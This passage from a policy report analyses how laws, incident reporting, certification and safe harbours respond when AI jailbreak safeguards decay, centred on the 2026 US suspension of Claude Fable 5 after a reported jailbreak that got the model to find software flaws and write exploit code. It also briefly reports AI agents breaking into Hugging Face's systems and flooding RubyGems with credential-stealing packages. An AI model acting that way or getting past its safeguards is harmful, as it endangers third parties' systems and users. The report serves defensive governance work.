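| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Yes, if the risk is no longer acceptable; no deadline | Serious incidents, without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
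| AI Act, Articles 20, 72 and 73 (high-risk systems) | Yes, immediately, under Article 20; Article 72 requires only monitoring | Serious incidents, within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Only if its own framework promises a fix | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if its own framework promises a fix | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

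None of these laws sets a number of days for the fix itself. The same is true of the EU ban on AI-generated intimate images and the duty of reasonable security, although both require some response to a known attack. This is reasonable because some repairs take far longer than others and a rushed one can make matters worse. But a provider could meet every reporting deadline and still leave its filter broken for months. Legislators could close this gap with a short deadline for limiting the harm and a more flexible one for the permanent fix.

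### Learning of new attacks

A provider can discover attacks by testing its own system and by monitoring how people use it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though the policy is unpopular with customers.

Outside researchers find attacks that providers miss, but often have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic rely on bounty programmes, which pay approved researchers for their findings. These researchers have to sign a secrecy agreement and submit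 their work to graders who do not publish their criteria.

Secrecy agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing an unfixed jailbreak could help criminals. But Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A researcher whose attack works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. The agreements also keep regulators from learning that a safeguard failed and when the provider found out. That date is often the most important fact in deciding whether the provider complied.

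After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons because of outside pressure, not because the risks differ.

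Google disagrees that such programmes are the right answer. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company's position is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. When they tried these tools, they found that a thumbs-down button lets users label an answer unsafe, but users get no confirmation of receipt and no space to describe the jailbreak method. A separate form for unlawful content warns that Google may take no action.

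Google's argument is reasonable for the refusals built into a model but much less convincing for classifiers, which are quicker to retrain. And even if a fix takes a long time, the provider can use the report immediately to look for the attack in its usage records or restrict the affected feature.

Fear of liability may also keep companies from setting up a proper channel for receiving warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could help an injured person prove negligence. The written warnings in the Illuminate case showed that this fear has some basis, but the lack of a channel is also a weak defence.

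Lawmakers can make providers less afraid of creating a record of incidents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, suggests also shielding providers from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. LawAI also wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that developers don't benefit from failing to look for them. Any protection should cover the report itself but not a failure to act on it. Otherwise a provider could escape liability for a known flaw simply by reporting it.

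Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that companies could make now. Secrecy agreements would still cover the dangerous details, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They could warn governments and other affected companies at any time. Companies would publish their grading criteria, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Companies would regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways of stopping them.

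In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that receives reports, grades them, and notifies every affected company and the relevant authorities at once. Companies would have limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics, including how long each provider takes to fix its models. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

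A clearinghouse would hold a valuable collection of working attacks, so thieves would target it. It would also depend on companies choosing to take part. But its independent, dated record of when it warned each provider would solve a legal problem that better company inboxes cannot. The record would make it hard for a provider to deny receiving a warning and would prevent a researcher from exaggerating how early the warning came.

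### Grading the attack and limiting the harm

None of the laws in the table contains a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, but Anthropic has drafted one. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures against the worst class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also says it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

A provider can sometimes act without waiting for confirmation. It can widen the classifier's safety margin while engineers work on a better solution. It can also pass risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when it blocks a request to Fable 5. These measures annoy honest users, but they are easy to reverse, so a provider can justify them on weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown.

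### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the government shut the model down. Anthropic had released it on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

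On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without explaining the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

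The two sides give different accounts of what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials called the order a last resort. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that no leading company could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall.

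Anthropic later said that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, three less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and would get the lowest rating on the draft severity scale.

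The company ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product, but others partly support the results. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026). She thought the researchers had asked for help that people defending computer systems need. But Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not a reviewer chosen by both sides. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

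The government has not published its evidence. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member of Congress asked who carries out such assessments, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If he and Anthropic are both right, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had led to the suspension, though they may have tested them only afterwards.

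A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, which suggests that severity was not the deciding factor. Anthropic could have handled the warning badly even if it was right that the jailbreak was minor. Officials had a credible report from a major technology company, and the only reassurance came from Anthropic, whose product was at risk. An independent assessor could have given them a more reliable assessment within a day or two.

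The legal basis was also unusual. The Commerce Department regularly sends private "is-informed" letters telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, these letters often concern sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese parties, and the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the stated grounds as a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain a technology.

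Mayer Brown, a law firm, also points out that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeds the government's powers. Even if the court upholds the order, export law is poorly suited to keeping safeguards current, because it governs who may obtain a technology and contains no test for whether a filter is still good enough.

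The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier.

Fable 5 is an imperfect example of a safeguard weakening as attacks improve. Only three days passed between release and suspension, and according to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to low-risk work that the filter blocked as a precaution. If so, the dispute was mostly about which requests a filter has to stop. But the same dispute would arise if an attack appeared a year after release, and the government would have no clearer rule to follow.

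### Criteria for suspending and restoring a system

While the order was in force, nobody could say for certain what would end it. Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch the jailbreak and said, according to Tom's Hardware, that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described another option, making sure that nobody could jailbreak the models, which may be impossible. Failing that, a source said, it might come down to an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". A company can plan to patch a jailbreak, but it cannot count on preventing all of them, and it cannot know when its attitude has satisfied everyone.

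On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked two questions that could almost serve as criteria: whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

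A predictable rule could allow a suspension when four conditions are met:

- an independent tester has reproduced the attack on the product that customers use;
- the attack gives people serious help towards causing harm that they could not easily get elsewhere;
- no milder measure would contain the danger in time;
- the provider has received the evidence in writing, with a stated number of hours to respond.

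On the public evidence, the suspension of Fable 5 would have failed this test. Anthropic's results suggest that the help was available elsewhere, and the company says it had 90 minutes and no details. If the government had proof that a hostile group was using the model for something no other model could do, the answer on the second condition would change, and the answer on the third might too.

Officials may not have time to wait for a tester if a disaster could be hours away, so the rule could let them suspend access provisionally on a credible report alone. The suspension would lapse after, say, five days unless a tester confirmed the attack, so users would lose only a few days of access in a false alarm. If the evidence is secret, a tester with security clearance could examine it.

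The conditions for restoring access should match the reason for the suspension. If an attack prompted it, the agency should name the failure rate that the repaired safeguard must achieve, who will measure it, and how many days the agency has to decide after receiving the result. Lutnick's terms were very different. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as relying on the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

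These are promises about future conduct, with no measurable standard for the safeguard, so they do not go out of date when attacks improve. But another jailbreak is nearly certain, and neither Anthropic nor its customers can tell from these terms whether it would count as a change of circumstances.

Other companies have even less guidance. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control with technical thresholds, which would show every developer what concerns the government. The administration has instead relied on a voluntary framework for sharing models before release. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished when Conner (2026) discussed it in October in *The Many Open Questions*. Kessler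 told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", which may make them more careful but doesn't tell them what to do.

Unpredictability also discourages disclosure. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to talk to the government about possible vulnerabilities because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. If he is right, a harsh response to one report could lead to fewer reports later.

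### A graded series of responses

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the security think tank CNAS, recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. The government would then choose a response proportionate to that risk, such as patching the jailbreak, requiring broader corrections or identity checks, or cutting off public access.

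| Response | When it fits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the attack and add it to regular tests | It gives attackers nothing new | Almost nobody |
| Block the reported technique | It works on few requests and gives limited help | Users whose harmless requests look similar |
| Widen the filter for the whole subject, or use a weaker model for it | It works on many requests, and a proper fix will take time | Most users who work on that subject |
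| Limit the feature to users with a verified identity | The feature is dangerous in anonymous hands but valuable to known professionals | New, small and foreign customers |
| Pause the feature for everyone | The help is serious, and checking identities would not contain it | Everyone who uses the feature |
| Suspend the whole model | The attack works across many subjects, and no narrower step would contain it | Every user, including people defending against attacks |

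Each step should expire on a set date unless the provider or agency renews it, and a provider that passes a test should be able to return to a lower step. The appropriate step can also change over time. A patch may be enough while only one trusted researcher knows about a jailbreak, but a pause may be justified once somebody has posted it online.

With Fable 5, the government went almost directly to the last step. This hurt many people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British MP, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the order shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, and argues that keeping foreign safety institutes away from such models weakens the evidence everyone relies on. Lawyers at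 Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

Because the jailbreak concerned cybersecurity, Anthropic could probably have taken the narrower step of sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while somebody checked Amazon's report. People using Fable 5 for medicine, law or ordinary writing would have noticed little. Programmers would have been affected more, because security work is hard to separate from other coding. If an agency's rules had included this option, the agency could have ordered it on Friday afternoon, and Anthropic would have found that order harder to refuse than a demand to withdraw the whole product.

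### Fixing the safeguard and testing the fix

Anthropic trained its new classifier within the 18 days of the suspension. The company says the model may give information too vague to help an attacker in the few cases where the technique from Amazon's report still gets through. But the classifier's success rate of over 99% covers only that technique. An attacker who fails with it will try variations, so a regulator would also want to know how often those succeed. Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks either. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worthwhile or left users worse off and no safer, particularly if the original jailbreak gave attackers so little.

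The laws in the table don't require an independent test of a fix. The Cyber Resilience Act will require regular testing, but manufacturers can generally do it themselves. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government so that officials can test them, and a rule could require this in serious cases. The tester should run the reported attack, variations on it, and a set of harmless requests. The tester should also rerun older attacks that the safeguard used to stop, because a change that blocks one technique can let another through.

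It is harder to say how long a provider should have to produce a fix. Sangfor's automated process produces one within a day, while Anthropic needed more than two weeks with close government attention. A seven-day deadline would be too generous for Sangfor and perhaps impossible for Anthropic. A better rule would give every provider the same short deadline, such as 48 hours after a credible report of a serious attack, to put an interim measure in place. The provider would then have to propose and justify a date for the permanent fix, and it would need permission to lift the interim measure before the fix had passed its test.

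In the five-date case, the researcher's warning arrived on 14 June, so the interim measure would have been due on 16 June, four days before the harm. The provider could still have taken until 5 July to finish a careful fix. However, some reports will turn out to be wrong, and each time users will lose part of the service for a few days. The provider can reduce this disruption by assessing reports quickly, which the rule should encourage.

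### Telling those who must know

Most reporting duties begin only after something bad has happened. The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), part of the Cyber Resilience Act, requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability that is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer reports to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that opened on 11 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

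Suppose the Act covers the filter in the five-date case. Neither the publication on 10 June nor the researcher's warning on 14 June starts the reporting periods, because no criminal has used the attack yet. If the provider learns of the misuse at noon on 20 June, the early warning is due by noon on 21 June and the full notification by noon on 23 June. The fix ships on 5 July, so the final report is due by 19 July. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page counts the first two periods from when the manufacturer becomes aware, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a news report can be enough to establish awareness.

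Addleshaw Goddard also notes that a manufacturer's duty to report continues after the support period ends, but its duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. The manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on an old product that it no longer has to fix. The report is still useful because the authorities can warn people to stop using the product.

The AI Act's term "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that has caused none of these harms does not qualify. In the five-date case, a provider that follows the Code of Practice would have to report within 15 days, by 5 July, if the person was seriously injured, or within ten days if the person died.

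The definition may also fail to cover some incidents that cause real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. LawAI argues that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, so a literal reading would not have required a report. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to EU regulators, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. Neither incident involved a jailbreak, but a provider deciding whether to report the misuse of a jailbroken model would face the same uncertainty.

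California's threshold is higher still. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 generally requires physical harm, and harm from the misuse of a model must reach about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A single injury on 20 June would not count. When a report is due, the developer has to give only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. LawAI recommends adding near misses, and any incident the developer considers important for public safety, to the incidents that must be reported. Without such an addition, a developer would not have to report even a universal jailbreak until someone had used it to cause harm on that scale.

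Other providers also need the information, because an attack on one model often works on its competitors' models. California's authorities may share incident reports with the federal government and some state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have joined an information-sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want its members to publish how much they use it.

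The people who rely on a safeguard are often the last to learn that it has failed. A school that bought a chatbot for its pupils may want to switch it off for a week once it knows the filter has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and what they can do about it. Article 20 of the AI Act will require providers that take corrective action on a high-risk system to inform the organisations using it. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so a school there may learn of the failure from the news.

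## Certificates and safe harbours that can be revised

A school that buys a chatbot for its pupils cannot test the filter itself, so it may look for a certificate from somebody who has. Governments also look for certificates when they buy encryption software, and some laws presume that a certified product complies. A safe harbour shields companies from liability if they meet stated conditions, such as following a recognised security framework. Certificates and safe harbours both reflect what people knew at a particular time, so legislators have to decide what happens to them when attacks improve.

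### What a certificate covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product against the vendor's written security claims, and a national body reviews the work. Drawing on experience as an evaluator, Patel (2026) explains in *SoK* that the certificate means only that the laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, at one point in time. It does not cover the next software version or features that the vendor excluded from the test.

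A certified product can still have flaws. Patel mentions a certified device for entering card PINs that somebody defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and inserting a paperclip. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists several critical flaws that researchers found in products certified at high levels. Some of these flaws let attackers recover secret keys.

Certificates for encryption software have a similar form. The US standards agency NIST and its Canadian counterpart run the main programme, described in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. It certifies modules, the parts of products that do the encrypting. NIST's record for one module, used in programs written in the Go language, lists its name, the standard (FIPS 140-3), the status "active" and a sunset date of 12 November 2031. The certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode.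 Every full validation lasts five years, so the sunset date does not reflect a forecast of attacks.

A certificate for an AI filter should list the filter's version number, the model behind the filter, the settings, and the attacks the testers tried, because a provider can change the model or narrow the filter's safety margin without changing the filter's code.

### Expiry, surveillance, reassessment and suspension

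Certifiers have four main ways to keep certificates accurate as attacks improve, and the EU's scheme for Common Criteria certificates (EUCC) uses all of them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) contains the rules, which have applied since February 2025. The table shows how these rules apply to the five-date case, assuming the filter received an EUCC certificate on 1 March.

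| Method | EUCC rule | Effect in the five-date case |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Five years at most, unless the national authority approves longer | The certificate could run for more than four years after the harm |
| Surveillance | National authorities check at least 4% of certificates a year, and holders must watch for flaws | An official check before June is unlikely, but the holder must analyse the warning of 14 June |
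| Reassessment | A laboratory tests the unchanged product against new threats | Possible from 10 June, if somebody asks for it |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Suspension for up to 42 days, or a year with approval; withdrawal if an exploitable flaw has no fix | The certifier could suspend the certificate in June |

Expiry works even if nobody notices a new attack, and it suits safeguards that nobody can update, such as the anonymisation of health data already released. But five years is a very long time for an AI filter. If the cost of breaking a filter halves every four months, as in the earlier calculation of a review date, an attack that costs $80,000 at the start will cost less than $3 after five years.

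Official checks cover few certificates. If authorities chose 4% of certificates at random each year, they would check fewer than one in five during a five-year term. But they choose based on risk, so a certificate for a widely attacked product is more likely to be checked.

The company that holds the certificate therefore does most of the work. It must publish a way for outsiders to report flaws, record every potential flaw it learns of, and analyse the effect on the certificate. The EUCC requires this to be done in a time that suits how serious and exploitable the flaw is, but doesn't set a number of days.

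Under the Common Criteria, whether a weakness affects a certificate depends on how strong an attacker the certificate assumes. If exploiting the weakness takes a stronger attacker than that, the weakness is called residual and the certificate stands. Otherwise, the holder has to propose a fix, and if no fix exists, the certifier must withdraw the certificate.

Certifying a product against a defined level of attacker is a useful model for AI. A filter certified against all attackers would lose its certificate at the first jailbreak that nobody could fix, but one certified against novices with a small budget could keep its certificate until the jailbreak became cheap or easy to copy. The certificate holder must monitor residual weaknesses in case changes in the "operational environment" make them exploitable. It is arguable whether a newly published attack tool counts as such a change, so a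 rule for AI should mention such tools expressly.

Reassessment deals directly with safeguard decay. The same laboratory tests the unchanged product again, reusing earlier results that still hold and concentrating on the parts that new threats affect. Until recently the rules were vague about the outcome. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a product that passes now keeps its certificate or gets a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certifier withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. But a new attack does not automatically trigger a reassessment. The holder can ask for one, or the certifier can start a review for "other justified reasons".

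Suspension is the quickest response, but it does not affect the certificate's validity under the EUCC, even though the holder must stop advertising the product as certified and tell buyers about the suspension. If another EU law presumes that a certified product complies, the national authority must inform the officials who enforce that law, but the EUCC does not specify whether the presumption continues. A drafter should settle this, because a company sued over harm during a suspension will argue that its certificate was still valid.

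### How the US retired a generation of certificates

Sometimes a certifier replaces a standard and retires every certificate issued under the old one. On 21 September 2026, certificates issued under FIPS 140-2, previously the US government's standard for encryption modules, moved to "historical" status (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Federal agencies can keep using the modules in existing systems but can no longer choose them for new ones.

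The change was slow and well announced. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* records that the Secretary of Commerce approved the new standard in March 2019, seven and a half years before the old certificates retired. (Its text gives the retirement date as 21 September and its timetable as 22 September, an inconsistency that a legislator should avoid.) NIST also says that the new standard makes few major technical changes. Most of the old modules therefore became no easier to break when the deadline passed.

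Even with so much notice, many replacements were not ready. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing, compared with 614 full certifications. Providers whose new module was still awaiting certification could switch to another approved module, keep the historical one, or start using the new one early. FedRAMP told them that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here", but either of the last two options required them to record their encryption as an open vulnerability.

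NIST had tried to shorten the queue. In 2024 it introduced interim validations, which last two years instead of five, for modules that had been waiting since before January of that year. Accepting a shorter validation to get it sooner is sensible, and an AI certifier could offer the same option for a newly built filter. NIST can also retire certificates more selectively. According to its transition list, some modules become historical because they use an algorithm the agency is phasing out. If an attack defeats one type of AI filter, a certifier could similarly retire only the certificates that depend on that type.

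### When a patch voids the certificate

A certificate that covers only one exact version of a product can discourage the holder from fixing that product. Under the EUCC, a company may sell a product as certified only if it is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested, and a patch makes it different. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warned that vendors may hesitate to improve certified systems for this reason, leaving flaws in place longer than necessary.

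Under US federal rules, NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as if it were plain text. If a certified module has a known flaw and its maker publishes a corrected version, data counts as protected under the flawed module but not under the corrected one, which has not yet been validated.

Some evidence suggests that makers of these modules respond to that incentive. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* examined 415 validated modules and found no recorded public update after validation for 324 (78%). The figure does not prove that the rules caused the lack of updates, since some modules were new and others may have had nothing to fix. But a reader, Peter Hesse, blames the rules. Hesse writes that leaving a bug alone is cheaper for the vendor because a change requires a new validation, which is expensive and takes a year or more.

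FedRAMP (2025) changed the incentive by generally preferring patched software when a provider cannot have software that is both validated and free of known flaws. The exception is when the provider has already contained the flaw by other means, because the validated version may then be safer. The policy distinguishes a stream of validated versions from an "update stream" of the latest patches, validated or not. Providers must disclose which modules they use and show that updated major versions go to the validation programme within six months of release.

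Bouncy Castle (2025), which maintains widely used encryption libraries, began offering patches for its validated modules and cited the FedRAMP policy as the reason. It considered patches acceptable as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. FedRAMP is more permissive and usually prefers the update even if those functions have changed.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) carries the approach into the programme's new rules, but since October it has stated that the old validation does not cover a new algorithm added in an update. This matters for encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026) reports that the OpenSSL project released such algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later. In December 2026, only 23 of 854 certificate records covered either of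 the two main new algorithms.

For AI filters, the same distinction would let a provider retrain a classifier on new jailbreaks and keep the certificate while a laboratory checks the result. A completely new kind of filter would need its own test. That seems right in principle, but a 19-month wait would be too long if the new filter were the only defence against a current attack. A provisional certificate would help in that case.

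The EUCC also allows some patches without full recertification, if the laboratory assessed the company's patching process as part of the original certification. The company can then install three kinds of patch and has five working days to report them:

- a patch to parts of the product outside the certified boundary, which leaves the certificate as it is;
- a minor change of a type agreed in advance, which the laboratory reviews;
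- a fix for a confirmed flaw with critical effects on security, which the company may install while the laboratory evaluates it.

If a flaw is not critical but fixing it takes a major change, the company has to go through a review first. The 2025 amendment lists changes that resolve an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change, so many security fixes may have to wait for review. A company that wants to patch quickly therefore has an incentive to describe the flaw as critical, which at least favours fixing it.

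### Certificates under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require an outside certificate for only some high-risk systems, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. A notified body, which is an independent assessor that a national authority has approved, issues the certificate. Providers of systems for recruitment and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk will assess their own systems.

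Article 44 limits these certificates to four years for the listed uses and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend a certificate for further periods within the same limits after a new assessment. If it finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

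An improved attack could meet this test even if the system has not changed, because Article 15 requires appropriate robustness throughout the system's lifecycle. Notified bodies might not notice the failure, though, because the periodic audits they must carry out concentrate on the provider's quality management. An auditor could approve a well-run company whose filter no longer stops attackers.

The Act deals better with patches. A provider needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. A provider could therefore describe in advance how it will retrain its filter every week, with limits on how many harmless requests the new version may block. Updates within those limits would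 not require a new assessment. Providers who don't plan for updates this way may have to argue about whether each significant fix is a substantial modification.

### The standard behind the certificate

If the standard that a laboratory used is out of date, so is the certificate. Many companies in the EU also rely on standards without a certificate. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers until somebody shows otherwise. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

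A member state or the European Parliament can object to an inadequate standard under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. The Commission then consults a committee and can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. A researcher who has broken every filter built to the standard cannot start this procedure and has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to do so.

A restriction can be narrow. In January 2025 the Commission accepted a set of cybersecurity standards for wireless devices but withheld the presumption of conformity where a user could choose not to set a password. A similar restriction could remove the presumption from AI filters that fail against one class of attack, while keeping the rest of the standard.

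Standards develop far more slowly than attacks. The Commission asked for standards under the AI Act in 2023, but they were not ready by the original deadline of April 2025. The draft on quality management reached public consultation that October. Further standards still had to be finalised when the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reviewed the Act's amendments after their publication in July 2026. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

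If the harmonised standards are late, providers will have to show compliance without the presumption of conformity, which is costly for small companies. The Commission can fill the gap by adopting its own technical rules, called common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. These could be quicker to write and amend because the standards bodies do not have to agree on them, but the Commission has less technical expertise than the people who write the standards.

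A standard lasts longer if it describes how to test a safeguard and leaves the list of attacks to a separate document. The standard might require testers to use all attacks published up to a month before the test, adapt them to the defence, and record the resources needed for an attack to succeed. The test then becomes harder as attackers improve, even if nobody revises the standard for five years. It also becomes less predictable, since a provider cannot know in January exactly which attacks it will face in June.

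### Safe harbours that move with a framework

Ohio's data protection statute, in force since 2018, shows how a safe harbour can follow a changing standard. A company sued in tort over a data breach has a defence if it proves that it maintained a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When a final revision of the framework comes out, the company has one year from the publication date to conform to it.

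NIST published version 1.1 of its framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. With the one-year grace period, a company that followed version 1.1 had until February 2025 to conform to version 2.0. By then, version 1.1 was almost seven years old. Most of that delay comes from how rarely NIST revises the framework.

The grace period is less of a concern because the framework mainly directs companies to identify and manage their risks, and prescribes few particular tools. The statute also requires a programme designed to protect against anticipated threats. A company that ignored a well-known attack would struggle to show that it conformed, whichever version of the framework it used. If a framework for AI named particular filters, the same grace period would protect companies that relied on those filters even after ways to defeat them were widely known.

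California's SB 813 proposed a more direct benefit for AI developers. Under the version debated in 2025, private bodies designated by the state would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. The presumption would have applied only if the model was certified at the time of the injury.

In the five-date case, a certificate issued on 1 March would probably still have been in force when the person was harmed on 20 June. The court would have presumed that the provider was careful, even though the provider had known of the attack for six days. The injured person could have tried to rebut the presumption, but most of the evidence of what the provider knew is in the provider's own files. A presumption like this should lapse once a provider has a credible warning that it has not acted on.

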